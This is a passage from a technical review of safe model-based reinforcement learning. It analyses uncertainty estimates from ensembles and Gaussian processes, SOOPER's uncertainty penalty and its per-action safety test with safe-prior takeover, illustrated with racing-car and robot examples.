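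*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) does not require a known rate of change. Its algorithm compares each measurement with the prediction and resets the model when the gap is too large. But this kind of trigger can react only after the agent has acted on the wrong error bars.

### Ensembles of neural networks

For problems with many state variables or a lot of data, the usual substitute for a Gaussian process is an ensemble, a group of perhaps five neural networks that learn the same task. Each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m(z)$ for the next state and a variance for the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. The networks start from different random weights, and often each one gets its own random resample of the data. The average of the $M$ means is the prediction, and their spread takes the place of the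 posterior standard deviation:

$$\mu(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(z), \qquad \sigma^2(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m(z)-\mu(z)\right)^2 .$$

Some methods do without error bars and use the networks themselves as the plausible set. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) evaluates a policy under each network and keeps the worst result. The paper acknowledges that in many real settings it is hard to verify that the set contains the true dynamics. A set of only a handful of networks almost certainly does not. The proofs for SOOPER and ActSafe rely on Gaussian processes, so the evidence that either algorithm is safe with an ensemble is experimental.

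Far from the data, the standard deviation of a Gaussian process returns to its prior value by construction. Ensembles are not guaranteed to behave this way. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble's disagreement is computed without comparing new inputs to the training inputs. It grows in unfamiliar regions only if the networks happen to extrapolate differently, and networks with the same architecture, data and training method may well extrapolate alike. In an example from *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), networks estimated the strength of gravity from pendulum measurements. When the true value rose above the training range, every model tested gave answers near the top of that range and never higher.

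Larger networks may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that disagreement shrinks as models grow, even far from the training data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that networks with different weights learned nearly the same function and kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. More data does not fix this if the architecture cannot represent the true dynamics, because the networks then converge on the same wrong answer. Even so, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods, both in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

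### What recalibration repairs

Wendl and colleagues suggest correcting a network's uncertainty after training, using the method in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018). The method sets aside some data and counts how often the outcomes fall below each predicted percentile. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95th percentile, it relabels that value as the 80th percentile. A curve fitted to these counts corrects the other percentiles in the same way. On eight data sets, this reduced the calibration error of an approximately Bayesian neural network from 0.043–0.205 to 0.015–0.065.

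Recalibration makes the intervals accurate on average, over inputs like those in the held-out data. Suppose the car's held-out data has 950 steps on open floor and 50 beside the tyres, and its 95% intervals contain the outcome at every step on open floor but at none beside the tyres. The intervals are right 95% of the time overall, so recalibration leaves them unchanged. If a policy then learns to drive beside the tyres, its intervals will always be wrong there. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that good overall calibration does not guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical cases.

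A policy also tends to end up in the cases where the error bars are wrong. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a clear passage for 1% of the car's possible actions. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten have this fault, and several of them probably look like excellent short cuts. If a planner picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safety check, its chance of picking a faulty one is therefore much higher than 1%. Researchers call this model exploitation, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the main obstacle to learning with a model.

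Repeating the correction as the policy changes helps somewhat. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) recalibrate after every round of data collection, using held-out data from the agent's latest and earlier runs. In a simulated running task, their agent matched the best previous method with half the data. But that result concerns reward, not safety, and the correction is always based on data from policies the agent has already tried, while the safety check concerns the next one.

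### Measurements on learned robot models

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published five-member ensemble that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. If errors are Gaussian and the spread is right, 68% of them should be smaller than one standard deviation. At one step ahead, only 16% were, and Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 to reach 68%. At 100 steps, or two seconds, only 4.6% were, and the spread had to be multiplied by 31. The ensemble was much better at ranking its errors than at estimating their size, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error at 100 steps.

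The design is part of the problem. The five members have 89% of their parameters in common, and at every step of a long prediction they all receive the same averaged state. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Fully separate networks did better but were still overconfident. At one step, their squared errors averaged 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for similar networks with shared parts, although this comparison used only four test trajectories.

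Singh also tried a separate correction factor for each prediction length. For the published ensemble, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. The large errors still outside that range matter most for a worst-case check. The study covers one robot and one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so the factors may not carry over to other systems.

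Disagreement is still useful if it ranks the model's errors correctly. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a simulated run as soon as disagreement exceeds a threshold, which someone still has to choose. Their method requires disagreement to be higher where the model is worse, but not to equal the error.

Even the ranking can fail when a model works from camera images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compress images into an internal state and predict from there, the type that As, Krause and Sukhija use. Berger and colleagues started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement between the model's networks began high and soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the real error kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards familiar states, where the networks agree. The models also overestimated rewards.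 The study did not measure costs, but if the familiar states are safe ones, the same drift would make a dangerous plan look safe.

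## From uncertain dynamics to a worst-case total cost

Error bars give a range for the next state, but the safety check requires a total cost for the rest of the run. A small error in the next state can grow or disappear over later steps. If the car slides a centimetre wider than predicted at every step, it may hit a tyre within a second or two, or its driving program may correct the error each time.

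### The pessimistic cost of the safe prior

Write $\hat\pi$ for the safe prior and $V_{\tilde f}(s)$ for its expected total cost from a state $s$ if the dynamics are $\tilde f$. Wendl and colleagues define the safe prior's pessimistic cost as the highest such value over the plausible set $\mathcal{F}_n$:

$$\bar V_c(s) = \max_{\tilde f \in \mathcal{F}_n} V_{\tilde f}(s), \qquad V_{\tilde f}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\dots\right],$$

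where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ of a run that starts in $s$.

The maximum is outside the expectation, so the agent plans for the slipperiest plausible floor but averages the cost over the noise. If the model is calibrated, the true dynamics are among the candidates, so $\bar V_c(s)$ is at least as high as the true expected cost in every state. New data can only remove functions from $\mathcal{F}_n$, so $\bar V_c(s)$ never rises from one episode to the next.

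This definition does not provide a way to find the maximum. The plausible set contains infinitely many functions, and evaluating even one of them takes many simulated runs. The highest cost found by testing candidates is only a lower bound on the maximum. Searching for the worst error at each point of a grid over the states is practical only with few state variables. With 100 grid points for each of the car's four state variables, it would already require 100 million searches.

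### Turning the maximum into a penalty

SOOPER avoids the search by computing an upper bound. It simulates the safe prior under a single model, the posterior mean $\mu_n$, and raises the cost of every step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there:

$$V_{c,n}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)\,\Big|\, s_0=s\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = \mu_n(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t .$$

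Here $\|\sigma_n\|$ is the length of the vector of standard deviations, one for each coordinate of the state. With a large enough $\lambda$, $V_{c,n}(s)$ is never below $\bar V_c(s)$. This upper bound is also an ordinary expected sum, so standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate it by training a network until its estimate for each state equals the penalised cost of one step plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

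To see how large $\lambda$ has to be, take any plausible $\tilde f$ and let $V_\mu$ be the safe prior's expected cost under the mean model. Imagine a run that follows the mean model up to some step and $\tilde f$ from then on. Moving the changeover back by one step changes where the car lands at that step, and leaves everything else as it was. Adding up the effects of all these moves gives an exact formula,

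$$V_{\tilde f}(s)-V_\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\omega V_{\tilde f}(\tilde f(z_t)+\omega)-\mathbb{E}_\omega V_{\tilde f}(\mu_n(z_t)+\omega)\Big)\right],$$

where $z_t=(s_t,a_t)$ comes from a run under the mean model, which the agent can simulate.

Each term compares two Gaussian distributions for the next state. They have the same width $\sigma_\omega$, the standard deviation of the noise, and their centres lie $\|\tilde f(z_t)-\mu_n(z_t)\|$ apart. If this distance is small compared with the noise, the distributions overlap almost entirely, and the car's future is nearly the same under both. *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (2020) uses a lemma that limits the difference in expected future cost to

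$$\sqrt{\text{mean squared future cost}}\;\times\;\min\left\{\frac{\|\tilde f(z_t)-\mu_n(z_t)\|}{\sigma_\omega},\,1\right\},$$

with the mean square taken under whichever distribution makes it larger. If no step costs more than $C$, the square root is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$. For $C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, noise of 0.1 and a prediction error of 0.01, the expected future cost changes by at most 10 out of a possible 100. (An exact calculation of the overlap gives 4.)

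Finally, the error bars limit the distance between the centres to $\beta\|\sigma_n(z_t)\|$. Step $t$ therefore adds at most

$$\gamma^t \cdot C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{\beta}{\sigma_\omega}\,\|\sigma_n(z_t)\|$$

to the total, which has exactly the form of the penalty. Wendl and colleagues use a somewhat larger multiplier,

$$\lambda = C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_\omega},$$

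where $d_s$ is the number of state dimensions and $C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum of the kernel. The factor $1+\sqrt{d_s}$ also appears in *SOMBRL* (2025), which proves the inequality for episodes of a fixed length $T$, with $T$ in place of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. That paper uses the inequality for the opposite purpose, to justify a bonus that attracts the agent to uncertain places. The factor is unnecessary here. If the error in each coordinate is at most $\beta$ times that coordinate's standard deviation, the whole error is at most $\beta\|\sigma_n\|$, and Vignola and colleagues prove their version of the inequality without the extra factor.

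All this assumes the agent knows the cost function $c$. If the agent has to learn $c$ too, Wendl and colleagues replace it with the upper end of its error bars, and the rest of the argument still holds.

### How large the penalty is

Take $C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state dimensions, $\beta=3$ and noise of 0.1. Then

$$\lambda = 1\times 99\times 3\times\frac{3}{0.1} = 8{,}910 .$$

If the uncertainty $\|\sigma_n\|$ equals $u$ everywhere, the penalties over a whole run add up to $\lambda u/(1-\gamma) = 891{,}000\,u$. They exceed a budget of 10 once $u$ is above about 0.000011, even if the safe prior never touches a tyre.

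An uncertainty of 0.000011 over four coordinates is about 0.0000056 in each. After $m$ observations at one input, the standard deviation is roughly $0.1/\sqrt m$, so the agent would need about 318 million observations of the same state and action. At 60 steps a second, that would take two months. The value $\beta=3$ is also low, since the proven formulas gave between 5 and 10 in most of the earlier examples. Dropping the unnecessary factor of 3 raises the permitted uncertainty only to 0.000034.

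With this $\lambda$, every action would fail the test, including the safe prior's own. The agent would still be safe, because it would only follow the safe prior, but it would never improve.

Most of the excess comes from replacing the mean squared future cost with its maximum. The penalty then treats every small error as if it could turn a harmless future into the one with the highest possible cost. A good safe prior makes that impossible. Suppose the safe prior keeps the car near the middle of a lane and halves its deviation at every step, and the cost is 1 whenever the car is more than 1 metre off. The noise is 0.1, $\beta=3$ and $\sigma_n=0.01$, so the worst plausible error pushes the car 0.03 metres further out at each step. Because the prior keeps halving the deviation, these pushes never add up to more than 0.06 metres. Even under the worst plausible dynamics, a car that starts in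 the middle has an expected total cost below $10^{-12}$. With one state dimension and $\lambda=5{,}940$, the penalty is 5,940, although the total cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy.

The lemma uses a minimum with 1 to cap the effect of one error at the largest possible future cost, and SOOPER's penalty drops this cap. Restoring the cap would not help, since in the four-dimensional example it takes effect only when $\|\sigma_n\|$ exceeds 0.011, a thousand times the level at which the budget is already used up.

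A longer horizon makes the penalty larger, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice, through the size of the future cost and through the number of steps. At $\gamma=0.999$, with the budget raised to 100 to match, the permitted uncertainty falls to 0.0000011. Less noise also makes the penalty larger. If $\sigma_\omega$ is close to zero, the two distributions hardly overlap and the bound is useless. Assuming instead that the dynamics, costs and policies change only gradually from state to state removes the division by $\sigma_\omega$. But errors can then multiply at every step, and Vignola and colleagues note that the amount of data their proof requires would grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

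Implementations therefore have to tune $\lambda$ like any other setting, and Wendl and colleagues vary it in one of their experiments. If the model's uncertainty is typically 0.01 and the designer wants the penalty to take up a tenth of the budget of 10, $\lambda$ has to be 1, almost 9,000 times smaller than the proven value. A $\lambda$ far below the proven value can still be safe. If the safe prior's expected future cost changes by at most $L$ when the car's position shifts by one unit, then $\lambda=\gamma L\beta$ is enough, which is about 3 for $L=1$. But $L$ depends on the true dynamics, and nobody knows it beforehand. The safety theorem doesn't apply to a tuned $\lambda$, so the case for safety depends on experiments.

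### An adversary inside the error bars

Another approach keeps the maximum and looks for the worst dynamics by learning. Every function inside the current error bars has the form

$$\tilde f(z) = \mu_n(z)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)\odot\eta(z), \qquad \eta_j(z)\in[-1,1],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Choosing $\tilde f$ is then the same as choosing $\eta$, and one can treat $\eta$ as the policy of an imaginary second player who decides at every step how the model errs. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced the device in 2020, in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, with a second player who helps the agent. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues made the second player an opponent in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), to get a cautious estimate of a policy's reward. For safety,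 the opponent tries to raise the cost.

This estimate accounts for how well the safe prior corrects errors. In the lane example, the opponent's best strategy is to always push outwards at full strength, so the estimate is practically zero instead of 5,940.

The weakness is that the opponent must be trained, and a poorly trained opponent misses the worst dynamics. The estimated cost is then too low, and the agent may accept a dangerous action. An oversized penalty makes the agent miss opportunities, but it does not cause this kind of mistake. The opponent must also be retrained whenever the model changes. If the agent optimises its policy against the opponent at the same time, the problem becomes a game between two learners, which is harder to solve than ordinary reinforcement learning. Wendl and colleagues cite avoiding such problems as an advantage of their design.

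### The worst member of an ensemble

The method mentioned earlier, which simulates the policy under each of a few neural networks and keeps the highest cost, takes less computation. It doesn't need $\lambda$, $\beta$ or an opponent, and like the method with an opponent, it accounts for the policy's corrections.

The maximum total cost over five networks can be well below the maximum over the plausible set. Suppose, optimistically, that the true dynamics are another independent draw from the process that produced the networks. The chance that the policy's total cost is higher under the true dynamics than under any of the five networks is then up to one in six. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 networks, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. These figures assume that the policy was chosen without using the networks. The risk is higher if the agent chose the policy because it does well under them,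 and higher still if the networks share the same errors.

### Sampling whole dynamics functions

Vignola and colleagues give a proof for this idea by replacing the networks with random functions from a Gaussian process. Their algorithm checks a whole policy before the episode rather than single actions during it. It assumes episodes of fixed length $T$ and undiscounted costs.

Before learning starts, the algorithm draws $M$ functions from the Gaussian process prior. After each episode, it clips each function to the latest error bars, so that any part that sticks out moves to the nearest edge. It then considers only policies that satisfy

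$$J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d-\Delta_\zeta \qquad\text{for every sample } m=1,\dots,M,$$

where $f_n^m$ is the $m$-th clipped function and $\Delta_\zeta$ is a safety margin.

The proof needs only one good sample. If $M$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some sample lies within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics, at every input and in every coordinate. As long as the error bars contain the truth, clipping can only bring this sample closer. The expected cost of any policy under the sample then differs from its true cost by at most

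$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_s}\,\frac{T^2 C}{\sigma_\omega},$$

by the same one-step argument as before. A policy that stays below the budget by this margin under all $M$ samples also does so under the good one, and so keeps within the budget in reality. The error bars have their own failure probability $\delta$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, for all episodes at once.

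The number of samples follows from the probability that a random function happens to land near the truth. Let $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ be the probability that a function drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. The true dynamics differ from the prior mean by a function of norm at most $B$, which reduces the probability by a factor of up to $e^{-B^2/2}$ per coordinate. All $d_s$ coordinates have to match at once, so one sample succeeds with probability at least $p=e^{-d_s(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}$. All $M$ samples fail with probability at most $(1-p)^M$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

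$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-d_s\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)} .$$

Engineers already used random models this way in scenario optimisation, but the classical guarantee covers dynamics drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee instead covers one fixed, unknown system, such as a particular car on a particular floor.

The number of samples required is enormous. For example, if $T=100$, $C=1$, $d_s=4$, $\sigma_\omega=0.1$, $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and the kernel's largest value is 1, the margin is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. If the best policy initially known to be safe stays 2 below the budget, the margin can be at most 2, so $\zeta$ can be at most 0.00001. At any single input, a standard Gaussian value falls within 0.00001 of zero with probability 0.000008. Even if a match at one input were enough, the formula would require more than $10^{24}$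 samples.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. Their proof uses the same inequality as SOOPER's, so the excess caution they criticise in SOOPER reappears in the number of samples the bound requires. The practical algorithm is less cautious because it simulates what each sampled function would do to the car instead of adding a fixed penalty per unit of uncertainty.

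The algorithm also explores without a bonus. Among the safe policies whose simulated runs pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Learning stops when no safe policy meets this requirement. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes. They also prove that the final policy's reward is within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the reward of the best policy that satisfies a slightly tighter budget and can be reached from the initial safe policies by gradual changes. The algorithm may miss a better policy if an unsafe region separates it from the initial ones.

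### Results with 30 samples and with five networks

In the Gaussian process experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples and chose the margin by trial. The two simulated tasks were to swing up a pendulum without excessive speed and to swing up a pole on a cart without letting the cart stray too far. Over five repetitions of each task, the algorithm stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the constraint only under the mean model exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the pendulum, the algorithm also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

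These main experiments did not use the procedure in the proof. Instead of fixing 30 functions, they drew a fresh, independent prediction error at every step, as ActSafe does. Independent errors partly cancel. If nothing corrects them, 100 steps with a typical error of 0.01 put the car off by about 0.1, whereas an error of 0.01 that always points the same way puts it off by 1. A floor that is more slippery than expected everywhere produces the second kind, so fresh draws can underestimate exactly the danger that the plausible set is there to cover. Vignola and colleagues compared the variants directly:

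| How the samples arise | Pendulum, final reward | Cart and pole, final reward | Cart and pole, largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior, clipped (as in the proof) | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| New functions from the posterior each episode, clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Fresh error at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

The only violations came from posterior samples, which follow the data most closely. The mean of 0.025 and its reported spread are consistent with one repetition that exceeded the budget by 0.127 and four that never did. Five repetitions, with five test runs per episode to measure the cost, are too few to distinguish the variants with any confidence. The results do suggest that cancelling errors did little harm in these two tasks.

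For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled functions with an ensemble of five neural networks and require the policy to stay within the budget under each of them. They state that this version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it. They tested it on the same type of racing car as Wendl and colleagues, using a 45-dimensional input that included a window of past measurements. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The networks first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of cautious driving. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car earned more reward than it had under the initial policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget. Costs during learning were higher when the algorithm used the average of the networks' cost estimates instead of checking each one.

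In five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, the ensemble version also stayed within the budget and earned higher rewards than the safe methods it was compared with, including SOOPER. On the cart and pole, five networks were enough, and adding more increased the distance to the limit but slightly reduced the reward.

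## The test applied before each action

The pessimistic cost $V_{c,n}(s)$ describes a run in which the safe prior drives from state $s$ onwards. To judge an action that the safe prior might never choose, SOOPER puts that action in front of such a run:

$$Q_{c,n}(s,a) = c(s,a)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[V_{c,n}(\mu_n(s,a)+\omega)\big].$$

The first term is the cost of the action itself, the second is the penalty for uncertainty about where the action leads, and the third is the pessimistic cost of leaving the rest of the run to the safe prior. The agent trains a network for $Q_{c,n}$ between episodes, so each test on the track takes little more than one evaluation of that network. This speed matters because the agent takes 60 steps a second.

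### One episode, line by line

Wendl and colleagues call the procedure Algorithm 1. In episode $n$ it runs as follows:

1. The agent sets the cost so far, $c_{<0}$, to zero.
2. At step $t$, the current policy $\pi_n$ proposes an action $a_t$.
3. The agent computes $\Phi_t = c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t)$.
4. If $\Phi_t < d$, the agent carries out $a_t$.
5. Otherwise the safe prior chooses this action and every later one in the episode.
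6. The agent records what happened, adds the discounted cost of the step to the cost so far, and goes back to line 2, or to line 5 if the safe prior is in control.

After the episode, the agent refits its model to everything it has recorded, including the steps taken under the safe prior. It then computes a new $Q_{c,n}$ and a new policy.

Take a budget of 10 and leave out the discount. Two consecutive tests might look like this:

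| Cost so far | Proposed action | Safe prior afterwards | Penalty | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | The agent acts |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | The safe prior takes over |

The agent never takes the second action, so the run will not cost 11. Instead, the safe prior finishes the run. The first test already showed that, after an action costing 1, this would add at most 2 + 2 = 4. If the model is calibrated and there is no noise, the total cost is at most 5 + 4 = 9.

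### Whether the agent could still bail out

Each test considers what would happen if the agent took its next action and then handed control to the safe prior, even if the agent doesn't intend to hand over. Suppose that $\pi_n$, through some fault in its training, is heading through a gap to push against the third tyre for 50 steps. The whole plan has a cost of 50, but its first actions still pass. The safe prior takes over only when bailing out after the next action might exceed the cost budget. So $\pi_n$ doesn't have to be safe itself, and Wendl and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee also holds if some other algorithm trains it.

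The test can also make the opposite mistake and reject a safe plan. For example, $\pi_n$ might be able to drive through a narrow gap without touching anything, while the safe prior, which takes wide turns, would clip a tyre if it had to take over halfway.

A more permissive test would consider every possible policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with learning from recorded data, counts a state as safe for a given budget if some policy could keep the future discounted cost within that budget. Every such state has at least one safe action. More states qualify than under SOOPER's test, since the lowest-cost policy cannot have a higher cost than the safe prior. But an agent that relies on this definition has to find a policy that stays within the budget, whereas SOOPER's agent has the safe prior from the start.

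In *RBGA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test the agent's own plan. During the early part of an episode, their method, designed for robotic hands, chooses between an action proposed by a fixed policy trained on recorded data and one proposed by the policy that is still learning. It estimates the future cost of each action, assuming the learning policy acts from the next step on, and compares it with the remaining budget. If neither fits, it takes the action with the lower estimate. Because the learning policy may itself be unsafe, their bound lets the expected cost exceed the budget by as much as the learning policy's would, plus an allowance for errors in the estimates. With up to 100 guided steps, no discount and no extra margin, errors of up to 0.1 in each estimate add as much as 10 to the bound. In four simulated tasks the cost stayed close to the limit of 30, which is a good result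 for a learning method but weaker than a guarantee for every episode.

### A proof for dynamics without noise

Suppose that the dynamics have no noise and that the safe prior always takes the same action in the same state. Write $V_f(s)$ for its true total cost from state $s$, and assume that $V_f(s_0)\le d$ at the start of the run. The test may use any estimate $Q$ that is never too low:

$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\; c(s,a)+\gamma V_f(f(s,a)) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

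An exact maximum over the plausible set has this property whenever the error bars contain the true dynamics, so with probability at least $1-\delta$. (SOOPER's penalty is no use here, because its multiplier $\lambda$ divides by the size of the noise.)

Now let

$$B_t = c_{<t}+\gamma^t V_f(s_t),$$

which is the total cost of the episode if the safe prior takes over at step $t$. The claim is that $B_t \le d$ for as long as $\pi_n$ is in control.

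At $t=0$ the agent has not incurred any cost, so $B_0 = V_f(s_0)\le d$. Suppose next that $B_t\le d$ and that $\pi_n$ proposes $a_t$. If the action passes the test, the car moves to $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$, and

$$B_{t+1} = c_{<t}+\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_f(s_{t+1})\big)\;\le\; c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d .$$

If an action fails the test at step $t$, the safe prior chooses every action from that step to the end, and the total cost is exactly $B_t$, which is at most $d$. If no action ever fails, the cost so far never exceeds $B_t$, so it stays at or below $d$ at every step, including the last.

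The budget therefore holds in every run, though the constraint only requires it to hold on average. When outcomes are random, an unlucky outcome can still push $B_t$ above $d$ after an action that passed the test. The next section covers that case.

If $Q$ is too low by at most $\varepsilon$, the same proof shows that the total cost is at most $d+\varepsilon$, however many actions the agent has taken. The errors do not add up, because each test starts from the cost the agent has actually incurred and the bound depends only on the last action that passed.

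### Counting the actual cost

If the test ignored the cost so far and compared only $Q_{c,n}$ with a fixed threshold, it could pass every action even as the total cost exceeded the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, every action costs 1, and the pessimistic cost of then following the safe prior is always 4. Then $Q_{c,n}=5$ at every step, so every action passes, and after 30 steps the car has accumulated a cost of 30. If the agent adds the cost so far to $Q_{c,n}$, only five actions pass. The sixth would bring the sum to 10, so the safe prior takes over and the total is at most 9.

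A fixed threshold can be safe if the designer divides the budget among the steps in advance. If the safe prior would cost 4 from the start and a run lasts 100 steps, each action may raise the cost of bailing out by at most $6/100 = 0.06$. An action that raises it by 1 to get through the one awkward gap would fail, even if the car had touched nothing in the other 99 steps. With a running total, the action passes because the unused budget is still available. The running total also includes only costs actually incurred. In the first row of the table above, the agent sets 2 aside for uncertainty, but the action raises the cost so far only from 4 to 5.

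Yu and colleagues keep a running total of cost for a related reason. When a robotic hand handles objects, contact can produce cost in sudden bursts, and a burst early in an episode leaves little of the allowed cost for the remaining steps. They object that earlier methods that start from a policy trained on recorded data ignore this.

Neither kind of total limits the cost of a single action. If a cost of 4 has already been incurred and the safe prior would certainly finish without adding to it, an action that costs 5.9 passes SOOPER's test. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a limit on each action's immediate cost, recalculated at every step from the remaining budget and time. Such a limit might be a useful addition for a car that can survive ten light scrapes but not one hard crash. It could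 not replace the test, because an action may cost nothing now and still make a collision unavoidable half a second later.

### Why the safe prior stays in control

In the revised SOOPER appendix of August 2026, the safe prior takes over after a failed test and keeps control until the episode ends, and the proof relies on this. The January 2026 version of the paper does not state whether the agent may take back control.

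Without noise, the rule would be unnecessary. A step driven by the safe prior leaves $B_t$ unchanged, so the agent could keep testing proposals and take back control whenever one passed, and the total would stay within the budget.

This changes when outcomes are random. In the example, the safe prior takes over with a cost so far of 5 and an expected further cost of 4. Suppose the 4 is the average of two equally likely further costs, 0 and 8. If the safe prior stays in control, the total is 5 or 13, with an average of 9. If the agent instead takes back control whenever the further cost turns out to be 0, its cost so far is 5, and the test lets it accept actions that bring the expected total to just under 10. The average over all runs can then be almost $(10+13)/2 = 11.5$, which is over budget because the lucky runs no longer cost little enough to offset the unlucky ones.

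Making the switch permanent can reduce reward. One rejected action at the first tyre commits the car to the slow route for the whole run, even if the rest of the fast route is safe. Yu and colleagues' method avoids this loss by choosing again at every guided step, but its bound is weaker.

### What discounting does to the test

With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision with a cost of 100 at step 500, about eight seconds into a run, adds $100\times 0.99^{500}\approx 0.66$ to the discounted sum. This is far below a budget of 10, so an agent with that budget can accept the collision.

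The effect is clearer if the test is rearranged:

$$Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t) < \frac{d-c_{<t}}{\gamma^t}.$$

The right-hand side is the future cost that the agent may still risk, measured from the present step. While the car touches nothing, this allowance grows by about 1% per step. Starting at 10, it reaches 18 after one second, 33 after two and 61 after three, and it exceeds 100 after 230 steps, which is less than four seconds. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the future cost can't exceed 100, so from then on only the uncertainty penalty can make an action fail the test. A manoeuvre beside a tyre may therefore fail at the start of a run but pass four seconds later.

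This follows correctly from a discounted budget, and the proof is unaffected. However, Wendl and colleagues write the test on their project page without the factor $\gamma^t$, as $c_{<t}+Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t)<d$. Since $\gamma^t$ is never more than 1, any action that passes this stricter version also passes the test in the paper. Suppose that at step 490 the car proposes an action after which even the safe prior would have a collision costing 100 ten steps later. The collision adds 0.66 to the total in the paper's test and 90 to the total in the stricter one. The stricter test causes more takeovers, but that seems reasonable when the designer cares about undiscounted harm.

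### When the agent has to learn the cost function

When the agent doesn't know $c(s,a)$ in advance, the upper end of its error bars takes the place of the cost in $Q_{c,n}$. Wendl and colleagues get these bars from a second model, fitted to the measured costs, with a mean $\mu_n^c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n^c$:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=\mu_n^c(s,a)+\beta_n\,\sigma_n^c(s,a).$$

If the model predicts a cost of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta_n=3$, the test uses 0.5. As long as the error bars are valid, $\tilde c$ is never below the true cost, so $Q_{c,n}$ remains an upper bound. The cost so far needs no error bars, provided the car can measure each collision when it happens.

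If the costs and the dynamics share a kernel, the change is equivalent to raising the penalty multiplier from $\lambda$ to $\lambda+\beta_n$. A $\beta_n$ of 3 adds little to the proven $\lambda$ of 8,910 in the earlier example, but it would make up most of the penalty if $\lambda$ were tuned to about 1.

The error bars now depend on the assumption that the cost function, like the dynamics, has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space. Functions in that space change gradually, so a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the car touches a tyre is not in it, and no bound $B$ is large enough. In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, the agent learns collision costs that jump in this way, so the proof would not cover those experiments even if they did not use neural networks.

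A designer could instead use a smooth cost that starts to rise a little before contact and reaches 1 at contact. Since this cost is never below the original, keeping it within the budget keeps the original within the budget too. With the kernel of the running example, a rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 requires a norm of at least 10, which is large but finite. Yu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no costs of their robotic-hand tasks with continuous ones, though they did so to give the learning policy a more informative signal.

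## What the test guarantees when outcomes are random

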